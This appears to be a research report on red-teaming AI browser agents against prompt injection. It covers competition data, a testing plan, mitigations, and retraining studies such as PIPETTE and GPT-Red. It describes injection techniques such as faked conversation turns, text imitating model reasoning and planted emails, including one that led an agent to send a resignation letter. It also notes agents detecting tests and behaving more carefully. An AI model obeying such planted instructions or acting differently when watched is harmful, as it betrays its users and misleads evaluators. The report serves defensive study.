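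Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. Real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Only 8 of the 41 scenarios involved operating a screen, the setting closest to an AI browser. The developers have since released newer models, so the rates describe late-2025 systems better than current ones.

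In NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI reports that attacks effective against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. This suggests that a team borrowing attacks from elsewhere should favour those that worked against strong models. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their benchmark every quarter because fixed sets of attacks soon go out of date.

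### A worked run

Suppose the company chooses 30 scenarios and makes 20 attempts at each. At 12.9 seconds an attempt, the slowest average time Cohen gave for his fuzzer, the 600 attempts would take about 2.2 hours. Running 100 ordinary tasks at the same speed would add about 22 minutes, so the team could easily run everything overnight once a week. At 30 seconds an attempt, the attacks alone would take five hours.

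Before a fix, 12 of the 600 attacks (2 per cent) succeed, and afterwards 3 (0.5 per cent) do. If all the attempts were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall in the success rate would run from about 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points, and the team could be fairly confident of an improvement.

But attempts within one scenario tend to have similar results. Suppose 8 of the 12 successes came from the tax-document scenario and 4 from the login-code scenario, and the other 28 scenarios had none. Suppose also that after the fix, the tax-document attack succeeded 3 times and the login-code attack never did. Treating each scenario as one observation gives a rough interval for the change in success rate, from a rise of 0.6 points to a fall of 3.6 points.

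The improvement in those two scenarios is probably real, because chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2 per cent of the time. The interval is wider because it is uncertain whether other scenarios would improve too. If the 12 successes had instead come from 12 different scenarios, and 3 of those scenarios still had one success each after the fix, the interval would be about 0.6 to 2.4 points. The totals would be the same, but the evidence that the fix helps across the product would be much stronger. A team that cares mainly about the whole product might therefore do better with 60 scenarios and 10 attempts at each, which would take the same time.

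Even a clear fall in successful attacks doesn't prove that the fix worked. The vendor may have changed the model in the same week, or the agent may now avoid opening email altogether. The team can detect avoidance by checking whether the agent still completes the ordinary tasks. If the fix is a setting that the company controls, the team can rule out a model change as the cause by alternating attempts with the setting on and off on the same day.

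The fall also doesn't show that the product resists new techniques, because the team fixed the product with these attacks in mind. The product is still vulnerable to the old attacks too. They succeed in 0.5 per cent of attempts overall, but one tax-document attack still works in 3 of 20, or 15 per cent.

### What the company can change

While the company waits for the vendor to improve the model, it can limit the damage from the tax-document attack by removing the agent's access to webmail, or by letting it read messages but not send them. It can also give staff a separate browser profile that isn't logged in to payroll or file storage, and use its existing mail system to stop marked tax documents from leaving the company. Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, found that the 300 or so security professionals he and Sounil Yu surveyed most often protected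 AI with general-purpose tools they already had.

Such limits work however the attacker words the email, so they can stop techniques that nobody has tried yet. They are also easier to retest than a change to the model, because a blocked action should fail every time. The team should still look for other ways for data to leave, because an agent that can't attach a document to an email might paste the document's contents into a web form or a calendar invitation.

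Another option is to require a person's approval before the agent sends anything. According to the joint guidance, designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, not the agent. The approval screen should show the actual recipient and attachment, because an attacker who controls the agent may also control the agent's description of them. Approval also becomes less reliable when people see too many requests, since someone who approves 40 harmless emails a day may well approve the next one without reading it.

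These restrictions make the assistant less useful, and the company has to decide how much usefulness it will give up. Removing webmail matters little if most staff want the browser mainly for public web research. But if they want it to manage their inboxes, the company may have to rely on approval screens and accept a good deal of remaining risk.

The company can also press the vendor for better evidence than the number of attacks it ran. The Help Net Security article on repeated injections suggests asking how many distinct techniques the vendor tested, how the agent fared against an attacker who can try hundreds of times, and how often the hardened agent still completed its tasks.

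### Practical limits

Silent model updates are the hardest to plan around. The company can often delay a browser or extension update, but it usually can't keep an old model running on the vendor's servers. Participants in a NIST workshop called for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendor responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A large customer could ask for notice of model changes in the same contract, though a small one may have little bargaining power.

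Rate limits make this problem worse. If the vendor allowed 50 agent tasks a day, the 600-attempt run would take 12 days instead of 2.2 hours, and the model could change before it finished. Using extra accounts to get around the limit might break the product's terms, so the team should ask the vendor for a higher limit for testing or run fewer scenarios.

People's time is likely to cost more than computing. If each of the 12 successes took half an hour to reproduce and diagnose, the work would take six hours, nearly three times as long as the run itself. *AI is Everywhere, But CISOs are Still Securing It with Yesterday's Skills* (The Hacker News, 2026), written by a Pentera employee, reports the company's survey of 300 US security leaders. Half named a lack of expertise as a main obstacle to securing AI, while 17 per cent named budget. Pentera sells security testing, but the result is plausible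 because judging whether an injection worked requires knowledge of both the model and the systems it uses.

False alarms can make a fix unworkable even if it does well in tests. Suppose staff give the browser 5,000 tasks a day, one task in 10,000 contains an attack, and a filter catches 90 per cent of attacks but wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary tasks. The filter would raise about 50 false alarms a day and catch a real attack about every two days. Fewer than one alert in 100 would be genuine, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alerts.

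The team should report successful attacks privately to the vendor, because they may work against every other customer of the same product. It should also agree on a date for any publication and retest before then. Researchers differ in how they handle disclosure. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated with Meta before publishing harmful outputs from its model. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models. The only attacks they published were 95 against the open model Qwen that had not worked on any closed model.

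A useful report includes the planted text, the user's request, the product versions and permissions, and the number of attempts and successes. The success rate matters because the vendor may try the attack once, see it fail and close the report.

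## Experiments: does retraining on discovered attacks stop new ones?

A vendor can retrain its model on a working attack it receives. To find out whether this also protects against other attacks, researchers have run controlled experiments, mostly on small open models they can retrain themselves. They use an automated attacker to collect successful injections against an agent, retrain the agent on them, and test it with different attacks.

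*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers as sources of training data. The attacker that succeeded more often did not produce a safer agent, and may have produced a less safe one. The researchers suspect most of that attacker's successes were rewordings of a few techniques.

### How the attackers learn

The two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. For each attacker's goal, the model writes a group of candidates. A candidate scores 1 if the agent carries out the goal and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the candidates that beat the group's average. The strength of the push is

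A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

where r is the candidate's score. If one candidate out of 16 works, A is about 3.9 for that one and −0.26 for each of the others. If none works, every score equals the average and the attacker learns nothing.

Against a strong defence, almost no attacks succeed at first. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that a standard attacker then copies its first few successes and soon stops exploring. While successes are rare, PISmith gives the attacker a bonus for less predictable wording and multiplies the effect of each success on training, for example by up to five. Both adjustments fade as the success rate rises. RL-Hammer trains its attacker against an undefended model and a defended one together, so that it gets some early successes from the easier target.

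### More successful attacks, no better protection

He and colleagues ran both attackers against Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, small open models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The attackers worked on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, software and everyday tasks. Each pair combines a user's task with an attacker's goal.

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75 per cent of the pairs at least once and supplied 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39 per cent and supplied 4,282. The two were much closer on Llama-8B, where PISmith broke 27.32 per cent of pairs (1,783 injections) and RL-Hammer 25.18 per cent (1,671).

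The researchers then retrained each model on each set of attacks in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the agent learns to copy what the original model did on the same task with no attack present. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the task itself and earns a reward only if it completes the task without doing what the attacker wants.

The test used 40 task pairs from AgentDojo and three attacks that were not used in the retraining. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the markers separating messages in a conversation. The other two, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) and a genetic search, are adaptive. In both, a second language model repeatedly revises the injection based on earlier results, for up to about 250 attempts per pair. The table gives the attack success rate for whichever of the three attacks succeeded most often.

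| Model and retraining method | Retrained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Retrained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |

PISmith's attacks led to a weaker agent in three of the four settings. Only the first gap is large, and it is uncertain. If the 40 results are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between 19 and 11 runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap that big about 6 or 7 per cent of the time. The other three gaps amount to one or two task pairs each, and in one of them PISmith's attacks led to the stronger agent.

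On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke twice as many tasks and supplied two-thirds more injections, with no sign of a benefit across the two retraining methods. This counts against the assumption that more successes make better training data, though it doesn't establish that PISmith's attacks make worse data.

Retraining on either set probably helped Qwen3-4B. In a separate experiment by the same group, the genetic search worked on the untrained model for 57.5 per cent of a similar set of 40 pairs. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning helped Llama-8B. Against the untrained model, TAP worked on 3 of the 40 pairs and the genetic search on 7, while the most successful attack against each of the two retrained versions worked on 10 and 11. That attack may have been ChatInject, which often worked on the untrained Llama-8B too.

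### Many rewordings of a few techniques

PISmith and RL-Hammer both give the attacker a bonus for not repeating itself, but they measure variety by wording. PISmith's bonus depends on how predictable the next word is, and it shrinks once successes become common. RL-Hammer's bonus depends on how much the texts differ, so its attacker was rewarded for changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text.

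To test whether the attackers had stopped finding new techniques, He and colleagues needed a measure that ignores wording. A language model first describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. One description might read "claims that the user's task is finished, then issues new instructions". A second program turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.

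They then look for a small set of basic patterns from which they can rebuild all the descriptions. The method, called dictionary learning, minimises

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

where X holds the embeddings, D holds the patterns (32 of them in this study) and Γ records how much of each pattern goes into each description. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalises using many patterns at once, and α sets the balance between the two. An injection that poses as an accountant's note and also claims that the user's task is finished would draw on two patterns.

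The method picks the patterns that best rebuild the description of a new injection. Another language model then rates how fully those patterns explain the attack, and the researchers convert the rating to a score from 0 to 1. A reworded version of a familiar trick should score close to 1 and a new technique close to 0.

He and colleagues used this score to measure how much of ChatInject the attackers had already discovered by other means. Every 25 training steps, they built a dictionary from each attacker's successful injections so far and scored the ChatInject attacks against it. The score for RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. The score for PISmith's stagnated or got slightly worse after the first two rounds. Both attackers still found successful injections, but adding them to the dictionary did little to help explain an unfamiliar attack.

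This is good evidence that the attackers got stuck, but nobody has checked the rating model against human judgements, and a mistake in how it identifies a "new technique" would affect every score. He and colleagues don't claim that narrow coverage is the only reason for the poor protection.

This is the problem raised earlier with discovery curves: new findings slowed because the attackers were stuck, even though other attacks still worked.

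### Paying the attacker for new techniques

PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, adds a novelty bonus to the ordinary reward for a successful injection. The bonus is 1 minus the injection's score against the current dictionary, so if the dictionary already explains 90 per cent of an attack, the bonus is 0.1. Failed injections earn no bonus, however original, because otherwise the attacker could collect rewards for nonsense.

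PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps, adding successful attacks that scored below 0.5 and keeping the older ones. Repeating a technique that is already in the dictionary earns almost no bonus, so keeping the old entries also stops the attacker from gaining a bonus by returning to earlier techniques.

This attacker broke slightly more of the training tasks than PISmith did on Qwen3-4B (70.54 per cent) and many more on Llama-8B (41.07 per cent). More importantly, training on its attacks produced the most resistant agent in all four settings. With reinforcement learning, the worst-case attack success rate was 20 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 10 per cent for Llama-8B. With fine-tuning, it was 2.5 and 5 per cent. Across the four settings, these rates amount to 15 successes in 160 tests, compared with 33 after training on RL-Hammer's attacks and 43 after training on PISmith's.

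Variety may not explain all of this advantage. PIPETTE also supplied the most injections (8,299 for Qwen3-4B) and worked on 12 task pairs per training step, while the other two worked on four. A cleaner experiment would retrain on equal numbers of attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite one that did this for jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its own rules. In that experiment, protection against unseen jailbreaks improved as the training attacks covered more techniques.

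Although ChatInject was an unseen attack, the agent had probably already trained on injections that worked in a similar way. PIPETTE's dictionaries explained ChatInject much better than its rivals' did, with scores of about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-8B. The experiment supports the view that a wide search can find many of a later attacker's techniques in advance. It is much weaker evidence of resilience to techniques the search never found, which is the harder test. Damianakis and Psounis also cite a jailbreak study in which retraining protected least against the attacks that least resembled the training set.

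The same group reported an earlier version of the experiment in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B on static attacks and injections from RL-Hammer, which had converged on two templates. The success rate of one unseen family of static attacks, InjecAgent, then rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent.

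Damianakis and Psounis use this rise to argue that narrow training can backfire, but the evidence is mixed. With 420 cases, a change that size would occur by chance about one time in nine. In the same experiment, the average success rate fell from 33.3 to 19.6 per cent for the unseen static attacks and from 57.5 to 40 per cent for the genetic search. Narrow training protected against some attacks but not others, and a team that had tested only against the InjecAgent family would have thought it useless.

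In the same paper, the researchers tested the novelty reward over five attack phases, training a new agent on the injections from each phase. Without the reward, the attacks became more alike, and ChatInject's success rate against the agents rose from 20 per cent after the first phase to 25 per cent after the last. With the reward, the attacks became more varied and the rate fell from 50 to 20 per cent. This drop looks large mainly because the first agent trained with the reward was so weak. After five phases, the two approaches were only five percentage points apart.

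### What retraining costs in ordinary use

Retraining often made the agents worse at their ordinary work. He and colleagues measured benign utility on 97 AgentDojo tasks.

| Model and retraining method | Before retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 61.9% | 54.6% | 60.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 61.9% | 49.5% | 53.6% | 58.8% |
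| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 40.2% | 29.9% | 25.8% | 35.1% |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 40.2% | 15.5% | 16.5% | 29.9% |

Fine-tuning gave lower attack success rates than reinforcement learning in every comparison, but it also reduced task completion more. Llama-8B completed 39 of the 97 tasks before fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks and 15 after. Some of its apparent resistance may be incompetence, since an agent that can't finish its user's task will often fail to finish the attacker's.

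One likely cause is that the agent learns to stop whenever a page contains anything that looks like a command. Web pages are full of harmless commands, such as "enter your postcode" or "click here to compare prices", so an AI browser that did this would be frustrating to use. Ordinary reinforcement learning does little to correct the problem, because an agent that ignores the attack but gives up on the task gets the same score, 0, as one that obeys the attacker.

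PIPETTE changes the training in two ways. The agent first learns to write out, before each action, whether the text it just read is meant to redirect it and whether the planned action serves the user's request. A judge model then rewards it for making both checks.

PIPETTE then gives feedback on individual words. During training, the researchers know exactly which text is the attack. They can therefore calculate how likely the agent would be to produce each word if someone had told it to ignore that text, and how likely if someone had told it to obey. The feedback is

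log(probability when told to ignore the attack / probability when told to obey it)

Suppose the agent is reading email and the next word it might write would begin a command to forward a tax document. If that word has a 1 per cent probability under the first instruction and 50 per cent under the second, the feedback is about −3.9, and training makes the word less likely. A word that continues the summary the user asked for would get a positive value. PIPETTE caps these values and gives them a small weight, so the overall outcome still affects training more.

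With both changes, Qwen3-4B completed 64.9 per cent of ordinary tasks, three more tasks than before retraining, and Llama-8B completed 41.2 per cent, one more task than before. Gains this small may be due to chance, so the results suggest only that the method avoided the loss.

He and colleagues also added the parts one at a time on Qwen3-4B. By itself, reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks cut ChatInject's success rate from 46.2 to 3.6 per cent. Adding the written checks lowered it to 2.4 per cent, and adding the word-level feedback lowered it to 1.4 per cent. These extra parts had a larger effect on usefulness, raising the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completed the user's task from 45.5 to 58.1 per cent.

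The written checks helped much more in the group's earlier paper, where He and colleagues added them to fine-tuning on a narrower set of attacks. The average success rate of unseen static attacks fell from 19.6 to 4.2 per cent, although the genetic search still succeeded in 27.5 per cent of its cases. Checking whether an action serves the user's request doesn't require recognising the attack, so it can still work when the wording or technique is new.

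Defences that filter the input instead of changing the model face a similar trade-off. PromptGuard, which looks for injections, held ChatInject's success rate to 0.2 per cent on Qwen3-4B, a better result than PIPETTE's. But it discards any text it flags, including parts the user needs, and the agent completed the user's task in only 16 per cent of attacked runs. Yin and colleagues tested eight defences with PISmith and concluded that existing defences could not remain highly useful while resisting an adaptive attacker.

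### PIPETTE against adaptive attackers

The full PIPETTE system also did well against the two adaptive searches. On three models, He and colleagues compared it with the untrained version and, where one existed, another retraining-based defence.

| Model | Defence | Success rate of TAP | Success rate of genetic search | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
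| Llama-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15% | 30% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 50% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5% | 10% | 49.5% |

The results are most impressive for the two larger models, because they were easy to break before retraining but not after. Llama-8B had much less room for improvement. The retrained Qwen3.6-27B agent completed the user's task less often, in 87.5 to 90 per cent of attacked runs, down from 97.5 per cent.

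With only 40 task pairs, the rates are imprecise. No successes in 40 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent, and four successes is consistent with a rate of about 3 to 24 per cent. He et al. chose pairs on which static attacks had already succeeded against Qwen3-4B, which makes the test harder than a random sample would be.

The attackers, however, were fairly weak. The model that wrote the injections had only 4 billion parameters and stopped after about 250 attempts. It could see the agent's actions but received no instructions specific to PIPETTE. An attacker who knew that the agent checks each action against the user's request would focus on making their goal look like part of that request. Climbing the Hill, the attacker that broke the most scenarios in the AutoPI comparison, often did this.

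AgentDyn and AgentDojo also have much in common. Their tasks differ, but they share tools for email, calendars, banking and files, and some attackers' goals are similar, such as transferring money. Neither required agents to operate a real browser, so an agent retrained this way might do worse on a web page full of advertisements, pop-ups and hidden code.

### When the attacker moves after the defender

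Another study suggests that a stronger attacker could change these figures greatly. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates close to zero. According to Damianakis and Psounis, attacks adapted to the defences had success rates above 90 per cent against most of them.

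The defences that failed included Meta-SecAlign, which held the genetic search to 12.5 per cent in the table above. Damianakis and Psounis report that attack success against it reached at least 95 per cent in the other study. The genetic search that He and colleagues used came from that study, but they ran it with a small attack-writing model. The tasks and the defended models may have differed too, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is a good reason to treat PIPETTE's 0 to 10 per cent as evidence of resistance only to a modest attacker.

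Meta-SecAlign is a model retrained on examples of attacks, so the study shows that retraining alone doesn't make a model safe. Its predecessor, SecAlign, was trained on two simple types of attack and appeared to resist stronger ones it had not seen. Attacks also succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time against three defences that don't retrain the model. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text, and MELON runs the agent again with the request masked and compares its actions in the two runs.

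He and colleagues found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. Across the defences they tested on Qwen3-4B, the best static attack succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time on average and the best adaptive attack 41.8 per cent. Part of that difference comes from the choice of test cases, because they ran the static attacks on all 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 already known to be vulnerable.

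Google DeepMind's 2025 study, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, found the same pattern in a commercial model. Damianakis and Psounis report that attackers who rewrote their injections for the agent did substantially better than those who used static ones. Google trains Gemini on a wide variety of attacks because a model trained only on hand-written ones may not resist unfamiliar attacks.

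That training has left gaps. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's later tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts succeeded in 40 per cent of scenarios. When the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, faking a new turn in the conversation, it succeeded in 64 per cent. The unrestricted attacker could also have used that technique, so it evidently did not exploit it fully. A developer who retrained only on the unrestricted attacker's successes would probably underestimate this weakness.

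In all these studies, the defence did not change while the attacker searched for ways past it. If a vendor keeps retraining, an attack that works on Monday might stop working after an update on Friday. The attacker then has to search again, which might not be worthwhile if each search takes enough effort.

Even a frequently updated product stays the same between updates, though. If an attacker needs 200 attempts to break a version and can make 1,000 before the next update, weekly updates won't prevent the first successful attack, but they will limit how long it stays useful and how many people it can harm. To do more than that, each round of retraining has to increase the number of attempts needed to find the next successful attack.

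### Several rounds of attack and retraining

PIPETTE can't show whether this happens, because it runs only one round: the attacker collects injections against the original model, and the agent then trains on them. He and colleagues point out that retraining may create new weaknesses that a single round can't find. They also expect a second round to be difficult, since an attacker starting from scratch might succeed too rarely against the hardened agent to learn anything.

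OpenAI tried a continuous version in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), training the attacker and the defenders at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for a successful injection that follows the rules of the scenario, and each defender earns one for resisting the injection and finishing its own task. When the defenders learn to stop one attack, the attacker has to find another. Because they improve together, the attacker never falls far behind, which avoids the difficulty that He and colleagues expected.

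The most informative results come from a smaller controlled experiment on direct prompt injection. The attacker's text arrives as a lower-priority message in the conversation and tries to override instructions such as "never reveal this PIN". During training, the attacker's success rate rose each time the attacker found a new approach, then fell as the defender learned to resist it. Early attacks simply demanded that the model ignore earlier instructions, while later ones were more elaborate and included text that imitated the model's private reasoning so that the model would treat it as its own.

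Throughout training, Wallace and colleagues tested the defender on attacks kept out of its training, and its resistance rose more or less steadily. It also rose faster and ended higher than when the defender trained against an attacker that didn't learn. This is the best evidence so far that repeated rounds of training can do more than block known attacks, although it comes from a single developer and involves short text conversations, which are much simpler than web browsing.

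The researchers found that the attacker had not lost its earlier skills. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones at breaking almost every version of the defender. Early attackers did poorly in general, which suggests that later defenders had not become vulnerable again to old attacks. Rerunning those attacks at every stage would give more direct evidence.

Retraining can have side effects. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Anthropic, which trained Claude to recognise injections in the results of its tools. Early versions then became more likely to follow instructions planted in text the user had pasted in. Testing only web pages and emails would have shown an improvement and missed this side effect.

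OpenAI's GPT-Red also got stuck on a narrow class of attacks when it trained against a single defender, much as RL-Hammer did. Wallace and colleagues dealt with this by training it against many defenders with different strengths. In one run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one model often failed on others, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. PIPETTE instead gets variety by rewarding new techniques, and nobody seems to have tried combining the two approaches.

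### From the experiment to a released model

Wallace and colleagues then scaled up the method, using about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for a main round of reinforcement learning for a recent model. They used the resulting attacker, GPT-Red, to help train GPT-5.6. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for OpenAI's models since GPT-5.2.

The researchers split GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole sets of tasks from training, including all agentic coding tasks. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of the attacks. The researchers chose many of these attacks because they were unusually effective, so the rates don't measure everyday risk, but a determined attacker would still have plenty of opportunity to succeed.

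In another test, GPT-Red attacked successive models in scenarios based on the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. Its success rate fell with each model and was below 4 per cent against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red is a strong attacker, since it had found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in more of these scenarios than the human competitors did. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so it may be less resistant to other attackers.

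The competitors' own attacks provide an outside check, and none of them worked on GPT-5.6 after the researchers corrected one grading error. But those attacks were static by then, and people had written them for older models. The researchers acknowledge that humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

The comparison between models can't show how much of the improvement came from training on the attacks, because GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many other ways and OpenAI didn't release a version trained without GPT-Red. The clearest improvement is against attacks that imitate the model's reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 per cent of them, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent. GPT-Red had discovered that technique independently during training, so the result is strong evidence that OpenAI fixed a known weakness, but weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 resists techniques nobody has found.

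GPT-Red's training included situations like those an AI browser encounters. In some, GPT-Red rewrote the text of a web page before the agent read it. In others, it altered an advertisement or a block of comments in the screenshots that an agent such as Atlas used to navigate. But Wallace and colleagues say that it was trained less on images and on attacks spread over several turns, and both matter for a browser that views pages as images and works through long tasks.

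## What developers report about their own continuous testing

Months before it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI was using an automated attacker to test ChatGPT Atlas, a browser it had already released to the public. Its December 2025 post on Atlas describes a full cycle of attack, fix and release but gives no attack success rates. Google has described an elaborate test environment for Chrome, also without giving results. Anthropic has published far more figures, but it has changed its tests several times.

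### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections against the Atlas agent. Before settling on an injection, this attacker model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns everything the agent did and its private reasoning. The attacker can then revise and retest the draft several times.

Cohen's fuzzer has much less to learn from than OpenAI's attacker, because it receives only the assistant's reply and whether the assistant clicked. If an agent ignores a planted email because the sender is a stranger, an outsider may see only that nothing happened, but OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's reason and make the next email come from a colleague.

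In the post's main example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as authoritative and sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI tells users that its agents should ask for confirmation before sending an email, but it doesn't say whether the agent asked this time.

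According to OpenAI, the attacker can lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI retrained the agent, giving priority to attacks that still worked, released the new model to all Atlas users, and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. It can also use the attacker's results to find faults in monitoring or in the safety instructions that accompany each task, and it can feed attacks seen in real use into the same cycle.

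Outside teams would struggle to test this way because they can't read the agent's reasoning, retrain the model or see all the defences, and few could afford the computing. OpenAI hopes its greater access and computing power will let it find attacks before criminals do.

The post is good evidence that the search found a failure and that OpenAI released a fix, but it doesn't show how well the fix worked. OpenAI gives no success rate before or after the update, even for the resignation email, and no count of the attacks or techniques it found. It also doesn't report how well the agent performs ordinary tasks or any test on held-out attacks.

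Some outside researchers doubted that the approach could solve the basic problem. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who argued that red-teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic". He wanted clearer limits on what these agents may do and whose instructions they follow. OpenAI agrees that security is hard to guarantee and aims to make attacks harder. Whether that is enough for an agent with access to someone's email depends on how much harder attacks have become, and OpenAI published no figure for that.

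### The withdrawal of Atlas

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes don't list the December update, perhaps because OpenAI could replace the model without issuing a new version of the browser. A tester who relied on version numbers would have missed it. In February 2026, OpenAI changed Atlas again, making the agent more persistent at tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails. An agent that reads more emails is more likely to encounter one planted by an attacker, but the notes don't mention any new test of its resistance to such attacks.

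OpenAI launched its Atlas browser on October 21, 2025 and scheduled it to stop working on August 9, 2026, about nine and a half months later. *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (Hale, 2026) gives its lifespan as ten months, which is close, but SC Media's figure of 20 months doesn't fit the launch date.

In its notice to users about the withdrawal, OpenAI explains that it is moving the browser's abilities into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. It mentions security only to warn that a discontinued browser may stop receiving updates, not as a reason for the withdrawal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, a later version of the notice, gives no reason. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, presents the move as part of a plan to build one desktop "super app" and cut side projects. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that the testing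 failed, although Zenity's researchers were still demonstrating attacks on Atlas four days before the closing date.

It is less clear what happened to the protections, because neither notice mentions them. Since GPT-5.2, OpenAI has trained its general models on attacks from its automated attackers, so some of the resistance probably survived. *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that what the team learned went into changes released alongside ChatGPT 5.6. Safeguards outside the model may not have carried over. For example, the Atlas agent could not download files at launch, but OpenAI lists downloads among the replacement's features, so an attacker who takes over the new agent may be able to do things that were impossible in Atlas.

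### Google's simulated web

Google's Chrome team uses a private imitation of the web to test the agent behind auto browse, the mode in which Gemini visits sites and fills in forms for the user. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes thousands of simulated websites, including online shops, social media feeds and recipe sites. On the real web, pages change between tests and a misled agent could do harm. In the imitation, every run starts from the same clean state, unaffected by earlier runs.

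The main difficulty for Google's engineers was keeping the agent from detecting that it was being tested. An agent that detects signs of a test may behave more carefully than usual, which would make the measured attack success rate too low. Addresses that obviously belonged to a test site revealed the test. Google therefore lets the agent request a real address, such as YouTube's, but diverts the request before it reaches the internet to a local proxy, which returns a simulated page.

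Chrome would normally block such a page, because an attacker on the network could impersonate a site in the same way. The proxy avoids the block by issuing a security certificate for each site as the agent requests it. The test browser accepts these certificates because Google has already installed its own certificate authority in it. An attacker on the network would need administrative access to an ordinary user's computer to do the same.

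AI agents also build the sites. A person describes the tasks to test, one agent writes a specification, another writes the code, and several more look for faults. A simulated shop may have a basket that keeps its contents, working discount codes and a checkout with several steps. Google wants this much detail because agents also notice pages that seem half finished.

Engineers can plant an injection at any step of a task, in text, in an image or in the labels that screen readers use. At first they selected the attack with an extra setting in the page's address, but models often detected this setting and identified the task as a test, according to Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026). They now put the attack's identifier in a hidden part of the request, so the address looks normal.

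An engineer can write and test a few dozen attacks a day by hand. With the automated system, each engineer can test more than 1,000 variants a day, over 30 times as many. But a thousand variants may contain only a few techniques. Thirty times as much testing is about five doublings, and if discoveries followed the pattern Böhme and Falk found in ordinary software, each doubling would add roughly the same number of new findings.

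Google doesn't report attack success rates from the mirror dimension, or how many techniques were found and faults fixed, so nobody outside Google can tell from this account how much safer auto browse has become. Its engineers have, however, solved several problems that make other tests unrealistic, and an outside team could copy some of their methods.

### Anthropic's results over time

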